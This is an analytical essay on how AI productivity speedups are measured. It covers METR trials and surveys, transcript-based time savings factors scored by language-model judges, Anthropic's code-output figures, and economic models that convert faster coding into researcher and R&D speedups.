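METR says that refusals and withheld tasks lower the measured speedup from AI, and thinks the pay cut probably made both more common. Unfinished tasks probably have a similar effect. If developers abandon the slowest tasks when they can't use AI, only the quicker ones count towards the average, so working without AI looks faster than it is. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

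Errors in logging time are less predictable because they can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a developer sets an agent to work on one task and turns to something unrelated. Logging all the elapsed time against the first task makes AI look too slow, while logging only the few minutes spent on prompts, and forgetting the interruptions that followed, makes it look too fast. Differences in quality can also mislead in either direction, since time measurements miss both the benefit of extra tests or documentation and the harm of worse code.

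A reanalysis of METR's data gives some idea of how much the missing tasks might matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, a 1.06x speedup. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%.

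TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample. This raised the estimated reduction to about 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup and presented the result as a rough check.

Even so, the true speedup could be much larger, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the sample. One participant told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer submits ten tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, and AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 18.8, a measured speedup of 1.06x. If the developer also withheld one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, the true totals are 40 hours and 20.8 hours, a speedup of 1.9x.

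But the 20 hours is also a guess, because nobody did that work by hand. For the tasks where AI might help most, the trial therefore provides only the developers' own estimates. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### Asking about speed and asking about value

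METR's survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, included 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. One question was about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value, which METR defined as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- How many months would you have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's?
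- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median answer for value was 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question, compared with 3x for speed. METR expected a gap, because AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's example, an academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the other 90% of the week is unchanged. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the academic could truthfully report a speedup of 3.9x, even if the website hardly matters to their research.

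Value is closer to what a forecaster needs, but people find it harder to judge. The questions about months and fractions should give roughly the same answer, since someone who would have produced half as much without AI should need about twice as long to produce the same amount. The answers differed noticeably, so some of the range from 1.4x to 2x comes from the wording.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to what the developers in the first trial believed at the time, though the measured effect on their speed was 0.84x. The survey covered different people and many kinds of work, so 1.3x could be right for them. Still, a year of hindsight doesn't seem to have made people more sceptical about the tools of early 2025.

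METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know about the gap that METR found in its first trial, so they may have corrected for it or overcorrected. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do. METR leans slightly towards thinking that knowing about the gap made their answers more accurate. METR also analysed transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with Claude Code, which it treats as a soft upper limit.

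The very high answers look doubtful. Seven respondents gave figures of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of another two because their descriptions of what their agents could do didn't match METR's own experience.

The sample may also overrepresent AI enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. Those who used AI more reported larger gains. METR tried to check the answers by asking what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median was 29% of their salary. That suggests they find the tools useful, but it is weak evidence for how large the speedup is, because most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

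### Estimates from inside AI companies

Anthropic's staff report larger gains than METR's respondents. According to Kwa, the median respondent to the company's March 2026 survey said AI had increased their output fourfold. A few months earlier, LessWrong user wunan pointed to an estimate by Anthropic researchers that Claude Opus 4.5 sped up their research by 2x to 3x.

These surveys are smaller and less detailed than METR's. METR lists fewer than 20 respondents for those published with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 130 for a Slack poll published with a later model, Mythos. METR also suspects that Anthropic's respondents count everything they now do with AI, including work they would never have done by hand. If so, their answers have the same problem as the academic's website.

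Estimates from late 2024 were far lower. The AI Futures Project asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, and they estimated about 1.1x to 1.2x. But their answers described the whole company, whose progress also depends on computing power.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four researchers at leading AI companies | Late 2024 | Their company's algorithmic progress | 1.1x to 1.2x |
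| Anthropic researchers | Late 2025 | Their research speed with Opus 4.5 | 2x to 3x |
| METR's 349 respondents | Early 2026 | The value of their work | 1.4x to 2x |
| METR's 349 respondents | Early 2026 | Their speed | 3x |
| Anthropic staff | March 2026 | Their output | 4x |

Reading this table as a trend from 1.1x to 4x would exaggerate the change, because a person's own work can go twice as fast while their company's overall progress barely speeds up. METR's answers for 2025 and 2026, which rose from 1.3x to 2x, are a better guide to the trend because the same people answered the same question about both years, though they depend on how well people remember 2025.

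### How much to discount a self-report

One person replying to wunan's post rejected the Anthropic estimate outright because people in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. Kwa also thinks self-reports should be adjusted downward, but argues that the trial participants overestimated partly because they were inexperienced with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff.

The trial offers only limited support for Kwa's argument. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though 93% had used language models. But those who already knew Cursor were slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues consider the role of inexperience unclear. A longer learning effect remains possible, since someone who has used agents every day for a year has far more than 50 hours of practice.

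Inexperience could also explain why the developers were slow without explaining why they didn't notice. Practice should help people write better prompts and recognise tasks the agent will fail at, but it doesn't show them how long their work would have taken without AI. As they do less of it by hand, they may also remember their old pace less accurately.

Improvements in the tools are a stronger reason to expect real gains. METR notes that surveys have generally produced higher figures than experiments, but most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later and covered much better tools. Part of the gap may therefore be real progress. METR knows of only one study that compared felt and measured effects for the same people on the same measure, which is its own first trial.

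The error in the 2025 trial could be applied to today's estimates in two ways. The developers thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long. The true figure was therefore 1.49 times their estimate, or 39 percentage points above it. The two calculations match for the trial, but they give quite different results for larger speedups.

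| Reported speedup | If people understate time with AI by the same ratio | If they are wrong by the same 39 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 3x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |

For example, someone who reports 4x believes their work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. Multiplying that share by 1.49 gives 37%, a speedup of 2.7x, while adding 39 percentage points gives 64%, or 1.6x. There is no evidence that today's users make either error, and neither adjustment corrects for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy. But the table shows that an error as large as the one in 2025 would still leave a real speedup. The trial is therefore a good reason to doubt the size of a reported 4x speedup, but it is weak evidence that AI still slows people down.

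Experience can also mislead people when their work changes, as it did for the interpretability researcher who had to cut a forecast to 1.5–2x.

### Trials on research tasks

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes how twelve applied AI researchers tried to produce an empirical paper with AI in a single session. They worked in three teams of four and could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT or Copilot. They found AI useful for reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified, but they struggled to read, check and combine everything the AI produced before the deadline.

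All of them already knew the tools, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation. The deadline probably made the problem worse, since a team with another week could have checked more. No team worked without AI, so the sprint can't show whether AI saved time overall.

METR has been looking for ways to run a proper trial when people won't give up AI. It could pay participants more for a shorter, more intensive experiment. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same task.

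METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of that last approach. Participants had to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new data, run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

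This design avoids several problems in METR's second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't hold back tasks because METR chooses them. Counting only active time also makes it clearer what participants should log while an agent works alone.

The result covers only one task, though, and that task suits agents well because a timer shows whether each change helped. The ratio also depends on the Opus 4.6 group's final result. If that group's progress had nearly stopped by the eighth hour, a slightly better result with Fable 5 could produce a large time ratio. A graph of both groups' progress over the eight hours is more informative than the ratio.

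The 1.8x is also a comparison between two AI models, so it can't be compared directly with the 3x or 4x from surveys, which compare working with AI to working without it. To calculate the speedup over working without AI on this task, METR would need to know how long a person without AI takes to match the Opus 4.6 group. If that takes 16 hours, for example, the speedup from Fable 5 is 16 / 4.4, or 3.6x.

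## Estimating hours saved from agent transcripts

Researchers struggle to find people willing to work without AI, but they can instead estimate hours saved from transcripts of coding-agent sessions, which people produce during ordinary work. METR used such transcripts to estimate time savings of 1.5x to 13x for its own staff, but it thinks their true productivity gain is substantially lower.

### How METR calculates the factor

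METR's Amy Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff produced in January 2026, leaving out any with confidential information. For each person and day, Deng calculated a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated hours without AI / hours spent with the agent

Two language models produce the top number. GPT-4o first shortens each transcript by summarising what the agent did, but keeps the code changes. GPT-5, which Deng calls the judge, then works out which tasks succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results.

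The judge gives no credit for failed or abandoned work, or for work that exists only because of the agent, such as configuring it or fixing trivial bugs it introduced. The judge decides whether a task succeeded mostly from what the user typed next. It counts a reply such as "That's wrong" as a failure and a move to a new topic without complaint as a success.

The denominator is attention time, which Deng counts in ten-minute windows that contain at least one typed message. If a researcher has three sessions open for two hours and types messages to all three agents in six of the twelve windows, that counts as one hour of attention. If the judge estimates the finished work at 1, 2 and 3 hours, the total is 6 hours and the factor for the day is 6x. Counting the windows separately for each session would give three hours of attention and a factor of 2x.

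*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of coding-agent sessions, measures time in a way that is closer to elapsed time than METR's method. It counts the whole session except pauses of more than two minutes in which neither the person nor the agent does anything. If an agent works alone for 50 minutes after one message, this method adds about 50 minutes, while METR's adds only 10.

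### Seven people and their agents

The range of 1.5x to 13x allows for day-to-day variation. METR's central estimates run from 2.1x to 11.6x. The table also gives each person's concurrency, which is the average number of main agents working at once while at least one was active. A main agent is one the person deals with directly, not a helper launched by another agent. The fourth column divides the factor by concurrency.

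| Staff member | Time savings factor | Main agents at once | Factor per main agent | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.32 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.52 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.40 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.17 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3x | 1.19 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2x | 1.26 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1x | 1.05 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

A had the highest factor and the most agents. METR thinks running several agents may raise the factor substantially, but notes that the data can't establish the cause.

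A also differs from the others in writing a detailed plan and instructions for checking the work before an agent starts, so agents can sometimes run alone for one to three hours or more. This would raise the factor even with one agent at a time, because the hours an agent works alone add no attention time. These long runs could also lead to high concurrency, because someone whose agent can finish long tasks alone has time to start another. Tasks that suit agents would then produce both a high factor and high concurrency.

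The difference in concurrency is also too small to explain the whole gap. A ran 2.2 times as many main agents as G but had a factor 5.5 times as high. Even if every extra agent added as much as the first, A would still have saved more time per agent than anyone else. Extra agents probably add less, because they compete for the same person's attention. Among D, E and F, the person with the most agents has the lowest factor.

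Some of A's concurrency may not reflect useful work, because A sometimes used a loop that repeatedly gives an agent the same instructions, and the agent can keep running after the useful work is done. A fairer test would randomly limit some people to one agent at a time. Deng also recommends that future trials let people work on several tasks at once.

### How accurate the judge is

Deng compared the judge with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the code changes and task descriptions. The judge was usually within a factor of two to three of the human estimate, though it sometimes missed by more. The correlation was 0.83 on a log scale, which treats a doubling the same way for short and long tasks.

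A high correlation means that the judge can tell long tasks from short ones, but the speedup factor could still be wrong. If the judge's estimates were all twice the human ones, the correlation would be perfect and every speedup would be doubled. In most of the 34 cases, the judge's estimate was higher than the human one, which was also a guess.

Other researchers have compared judges' estimates with recorded times. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the source of METR's definition of time savings, describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an OpenAI study of how people use Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website.

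| Who estimated | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| METR's judge, GPT-5 | 34 human estimates | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recorded times for 1,000 software tasks | 0.46 |
| Developers on those projects | Recorded times for the same tasks | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | Average of the five fastest solvers of each Codeforces problem | 0.65 |

METR's judge has the highest correlation, but it also had the most information and only had to match other estimates. The other two models tended to overestimate, in GPT-5 mini's case partly because its estimates were compared with the times of the fastest competitive programmers.

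Epoch AI compared three judges on code changes from OpenAI's Codex project. The judges ranked the changes in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so switching judges could turn a 4x speedup into a 10x speedup.

METR gives several reasons why its judge probably overestimates the hours saved. Staff often specialise in the tasks they do, so they would finish them faster than a typical experienced engineer. The judge also tends to count a task as successful if the user quits without complaining. Finally, it reads each session separately, so if an agent fails at a four-hour task and then succeeds in a new session, the judge may count eight hours of work instead of four.

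In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a language model graded about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from their transcripts. When people in software jobs produced code, 89% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 34% were fully successful and had firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. A judge that treats a user's silence as approval could therefore give full credit for a lot of unfinished or unverified work.

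Deng also asked several staff members, at the end of a workday or early the next day, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks. All of their answers were below the judge's central estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. If the staff overestimated AI's help, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true factor is even lower.

### Work that people would otherwise skip

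Multiplying A's factor by A's daily hours gives an estimate of about 130 hours of hand work per active day. Over A's 26 active days that month, this adds up to roughly 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. A would have done far less work without AI.

METR calls this change in what people do "task substitution". It uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick.

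A's most extreme session had a factor of 196x. A used two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 tools for working with knowledge graphs. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, and it took about 4 minutes of A's attention. Someone working by hand might have tried only four tools and picked one, which would have taken about 137 minutes at the same rate and given a factor of 34x. Outliers like this don't explain A's high overall factor, since the mean and median across A's sessions were fairly close.

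METR has a rough measure of task substitution for one staff member. This person would not have made 3.5 of eight code changes without AI, and those changes accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, respondents said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work otherwise.

The speedup depends on how much the work people would have skipped without an agent is worth. If someone spends 10 hours with an agent on work that would have taken 40 hours by hand, the speedup is 4x. If they would have skipped 47% of that work without the agent, they would have done only 21.2 of the 40 hours. The speedup is then 2.1x if the extra work is worthless, and 3.1x if each hour of it is worth half as much as an hour of the rest.

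METR's note on task substitution treats the same problem more formally. In its example of the engineer whose code changes become five times faster, the speedup is 1.67x on the old list of tasks and 3x on the new one. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer needs both. With AI, the engineer produces as many documents as before and five times as many code changes, so value rises by a factor of the square root of 5, or 2.24x.

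METR shows that the gain in value normally lies between the speedups on the old and new task lists. The time savings factor uses the new list, so it should overstate the gain in value. But this assumes that people know which tasks AI speeds up and divide their time accordingly, and METR's first trial showed that they can be wrong about which tasks those are.

People tend to give agents the tasks where they expect them to help. Transcripts also leave out meetings and work done by hand, so the speedup over a whole working day is usually smaller than the speedup estimated from the transcripts.

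For these reasons, METR calls the factor an upper bound, but only a soft one. The factor leaves out chat assistants and other coding agents, which could in principle save someone even more time, though METR doubts they did for its staff. The ten-minute windows can also overstate attention time, which makes the factor too low.

### Anthropic's estimates from conversations

Anthropic's earlier study covered 100,000 conversations in its chat app, on tasks ranging from legal work to menu planning. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user spent with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a 5x speedup. Claude estimated that teachers planning curricula finished in 11 minutes what would have taken 4.5 hours, a speedup of about 25x.

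METR could use the times of people's messages to measure their attention, but Anthropic had Claude infer the user's time from the conversation, including time spent reading and thinking. These estimates couldn't include any checking or corrections after the conversation ended. If AI cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes but the user then spends another 18 minutes checking the answer, the speedup drops from 5x to 2.5x.

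In a January 2026 follow-up, Anthropic also estimated how often the tasks succeeded. Tasks at the level of a college degree had a 12x speedup, but Claude succeeded at only 66% of them. If users had to redo every failure from scratch, the average speedup would be 2.4x, even with no time spent on checking. Anthropic used a milder correction, multiplying the time saved by the chance of success. Based on use of the chat app, this reduced its estimate of AI's contribution to US productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year.

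METR also objects that Anthropic took the speedup on tasks people brought to Claude and applied it to whole categories of work. People are more likely to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Claude may translate a particular paragraph five times faster than a person could, while the rest of a translator's work might speed up much less.

### Larger studies of coding agents

Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to 7,524 code changes that OpenAI had merged into its public Codex project. It didn't know how many hours the engineers had worked, so it estimated how many hours each day's changes from each of 41 core contributors would have taken by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, that total was at least 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 1% in the last quarter of 2025.

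In the first quarter of 2026, which includes the month METR studied, only 5% of the Codex contributors' days reached 24 hours, while A averaged about 130 hours a day. Some of the contributors' work may have been outside the public project. Epoch AI also counted only code the project had accepted, whereas METR's judge could count any work the user didn't reject, including code nobody ever used.

Epoch AI's daily figures can also be misleading, because Epoch divides the hours for each change among the days when the change's author committed code. An engineer who works on a change all week but commits it only on Friday would appear to have done 40 hours of work in one day, whether or not they used AI.

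Johnston and colleagues used a judge to estimate how long the tasks people gave Codex would take by hand. In December 2025, 2.1% of users with individual accounts made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. The estimates don't measure how much of each request the agent completed. Some of the increase could come from people using Codex more often, which gives them more chances to make a long request.

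Their concurrency figures suggest that A's way of working is rare outside AI companies. In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time, compared with 11% within OpenAI. At some point that week, 29% of OpenAI staff had five or more agents working at once. These figures are based on each person's peak, which will be higher than METR's averages. Someone who ran five agents for a minute and one for the rest of the week would count as having run five.

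No one has yet checked a time savings factor against a randomised trial of the same people. METR suggests this check, which would show how far to discount the factor but would again require people to do some of their work without AI.

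## From faster coding to faster research

Agents save the most time on coding, so the rise in a researcher's total useful output (the researcher speedup) is smaller than the coding speedup. The rise in the overall pace of AI progress (the R&D speedup) is smaller still, because progress also depends on computing power. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the researcher speedup at Anthropic, where staff had recently merged eight times as much code per person as in earlier years. His basic model converts that 8x increase into a researcher speedup of 2.8x, which another researcher's formula converts into an R&D speedup of about 1.8x.

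### What half a day of faster coding is worth

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that went on the faster part, and *s* is the speedup of that part.

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and agents make coding 4x faster. The overall speedup depends on whether that half was measured before or after the researcher started using agents. If it was before, four hours of coding now take one, so the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.6x. If it was after, the four hours of coding would have taken 16 without agents, so the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, a speedup of 2.5x.

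Both calculations are correct, but they describe different researchers. Without AI, the second researcher would have to spend 80% of their time coding to do the same work. The 2.5x figure is also right only if all 16 hours of code were worth writing.

Time savings factors from transcripts require the second calculation, because they cover the hours people now spend working with an agent. One METR staff member had a factor of 3.9x over about two hours a day. If there were no gains in the other six hours, the speedup for the whole eight-hour day would be (6 + 2 × 3.9) / 8, or about 1.7x.

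The next table uses the share of time before AI.

| Time spent coding before AI | Coding 2x faster | Coding 4x faster | Coding 10x faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 75% | 1.6x | 2.3x | 3.1x | 4x |

A better coding agent hardly matters after the first doubling in the top row, but it still matters a great deal at 10x in the bottom row.

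Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, applies the same law to organisations. As agents wrote more of the company's code, human code review became a bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

### Eight times as much code

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same tasks, only faster. The mix of tasks at Anthropic has evidently changed, since its staff produce far more code. According to Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May. Kwa interprets the eightfold figure as a ratio of average output per contributor, so a few very prolific people could account for some of the increase.

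To convert code into research, Kwa uses a production function, an equation that economists use to relate inputs to output. The simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, is:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

"Other work" covers thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half, roughly the median value that people found reasonable when asked. If code rises 8x and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

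Amdahl's law gives only a 1.8x speedup for a researcher who spent half their time coding and now codes 8x faster. The two results differ because Amdahl's law assumes each piece of research needs a fixed amount of coding and other work, so extra code is useless without extra thinking. In the Cobb-Douglas model, extra code still helps, though less and less. For example, a researcher might use it to run a few more checks or build a better tool for viewing results.

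Economists call this property the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since an extra left shoe can't replace a missing right one. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity. Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of 1. Nobody knows the true value for AI research, so Kwa tried a range.

If *g* is the speedup per hour of coding, *M* the increase in code, *U* the researcher speedup and σ the elasticity, the general model is:

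*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1)

With σ = 0, the first equation becomes Amdahl's law. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way, both before and after they get AI. Setting *M* to 8 and β to a half gives these results:

| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
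| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 0.7 | 12.5x | 32% | 2.80x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The estimated researcher speedup barely depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work, because Kwa starts from how much code people produced rather than how fast they produced it. If extra code were a poor substitute, researchers would spend less of their time coding. They could then have produced 8x as much code only if agents made each hour of coding enormously more productive, which would free up plenty of time for other work. If extra code were a good substitute, researchers would code nearly all day, and a much smaller gain per hour would be enough for the same 8x increase.

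The table also helps rule out low elasticities. At an elasticity of zero, code and research would rise together and could at most double, so nobody would have produced 8x as much code. At 0.5, researchers would now spend only 17% of their time coding. Kwa thinks the true share is higher, so the elasticity is probably above 0.5.

The estimate is this stable partly by luck, because the effect of elasticity nearly cancels out when code output rises about 7.4x (the square of the constant *e*), which is close to the actual 8x. If code output had risen 30x instead, the estimate would be 5.5x at an elasticity of 1 and 8.5x at an elasticity of 2.

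The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a share of 30% gives 1.9x and a share of 70% gives 4.3x. Kwa is quite unsure of the 50% and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

### How much of the code is useful

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Anthropic itself says 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

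One reason is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives a researcher speedup of 2.1x in the basic model.

Kwa doubts that wordy AI code inflates the figure by more than about 2x. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5x its old level in late 2025, 5.8x in early 2026 and 8x after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones.

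AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa built a second version of the model to allow for this, with separate amounts of each. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two before AI, and AI speeds up the low-stakes half 22.6x and the high-stakes half 2.8x, the researcher speedup is 2.5x. It ranges from 2.3x to 2.7x across the splits that Kwa considers plausible.

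Some of the code may come from "Cadillac tasks", low-value extras such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. In the model, additional code already becomes less valuable, but people may write more of this low-value code than the model predicts. They may also spend too much time on code because working with agents is fun. Either habit would break the assumption that researchers use their time as productively as possible.

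Kwa concludes that the researcher speedup from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds 2x plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and around half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. The basic model then gives a researcher speedup of 1.6x. Rush also thinks that who Anthropic counts as a contributor matters more than Kwa allows.

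Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because he assumes that AI doesn't help with the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI made that half 1.3x more productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, even if somewhat inflated, would be consistent with AI giving some help outside coding.

Rush's objection seems the most serious because it concerns the one number that everything else depends on. Anthropic could largely settle it by checking what a sample of its merged code does.

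### From one researcher to the pace of AI progress

In April 2026, a few months before Kwa's estimate, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement there that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Anthropic added that most of the acceleration was in engineering rather than research judgement.

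Both claims can be true, because Kwa's figure is a researcher speedup and Anthropic was describing an R&D speedup. If every researcher at a company thought twice as fast but had the same number of GPUs, they would spend more of their time waiting.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a rough formula for this:

R&D speedup = (researcher speedup)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

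If compute stays the same, a 2.83x researcher speedup produces a 1.77x R&D speedup. The table applies Greenblatt's formula to different readings of Anthropic's code figures, using the Cobb-Douglas model and a coding share of one half.

| Increase in useful code | Where it comes from | Researcher speedup | R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | Second quarter of 2026, all lines counted | 2.8x | 1.8x |
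| 5.8x | First quarter of 2026, all lines counted | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| 4.4x | Second quarter, adjusted for wordier code | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| 2.5x | Rush's rough figure | 1.6x | 1.3x |

An April report would mostly reflect the first quarter, so 1.6x is a fairer comparison than 1.8x. Adjusting for wordier code would lower that figure, making it even more consistent with "well short of" a doubling. But Anthropic hasn't published its method, so the two estimates could still conflict on the facts.

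The exponent is also uncertain. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.55, the 2.83x would become an R&D speedup of 1.5x, and if it were 0.7, the speedup would be 2.1x.

By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to work about 3.5x faster to double the pace of progress through labour alone. In the basic model, that speedup would require 12 times as much useful code. Kwa thinks it could happen within a year or so.

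Kwa warns against taking comfort from the smaller number, because compute is growing too. It currently triples every year, which by the same formula speeds up progress 1.6x a year. This speedup doesn't count towards Anthropic's threshold, which covers only the speedup due to AI. If compute grew 8x over two years while the researcher speedup reached 3.5x, AI's contribution would be 2x, but progress would be 5.1 times as fast overall.

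### When carrying out an idea takes almost no time

Two exercises have asked researchers to imagine much stronger AI and say what would still hold them up.

Kwa ran the first as a two-hour game at METR. One manager and two researchers played themselves, keeping their real priorities for February 2026 but using imaginary agents. These agents succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person 200 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the best real agents at the time. The players recorded in a spreadsheet what they and their agents did over two simulated days, while Kwa judged how well the agents did on the harder tasks.

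Most players estimated that they had worked 3 to 5 times faster than they did with the real tools of February 2026. The speedup over working without AI would be higher if those tools already helped. Kwa thinks optimism may have inflated the players' estimates and takes the qualitative results more seriously.

Agents implemented each idea in about the time it took the players to describe it, so the players spent their time understanding results and deciding what to do next. They could try their three best ideas at once, but then struggled to keep the work organised. They also had to save long, well-defined jobs for the night so that the agents wouldn't sit idle.

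Afterwards, Kwa sketched a future METR project that takes 42 days, with agents working for about eight hours of that time. An agent builds the software for a new test in three hours, which would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. But the project still includes ten days of waiting for access to an unreleased model, and two more weeks while the company that made it reviews the findings. The project takes six weeks instead of eight, a speedup of only 1.3x.

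Tom Cunningham, another player, thought agents could ease these limits through prediction. For example, before sending a draft to a colleague, a researcher could have an agent guess the comments and fix the obvious problems. This would reduce the rounds of feedback, but only if the guesses were good.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on the second exercise. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each worker and thought 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Each researcher considered a past project of at least a month, and then the field as a whole.

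| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Progress across the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "50% faster" | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly much more | 60 years' worth in 3 |
| 4 | 10x | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 |

Most of these estimates are below 10x, even with 900 times as much thinking available. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that their experiments already had to queue for computers. Small experiments would speed up most, because writing the code is a large part of the work. But some methods work only at large scale, so a company can't replace every big run with many small ones.

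Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fast progress. Their answers still fit Greenblatt's formula reasonably well. Thinking 30 times faster gives an R&D speedup of 6.5x, before counting the extra copies.

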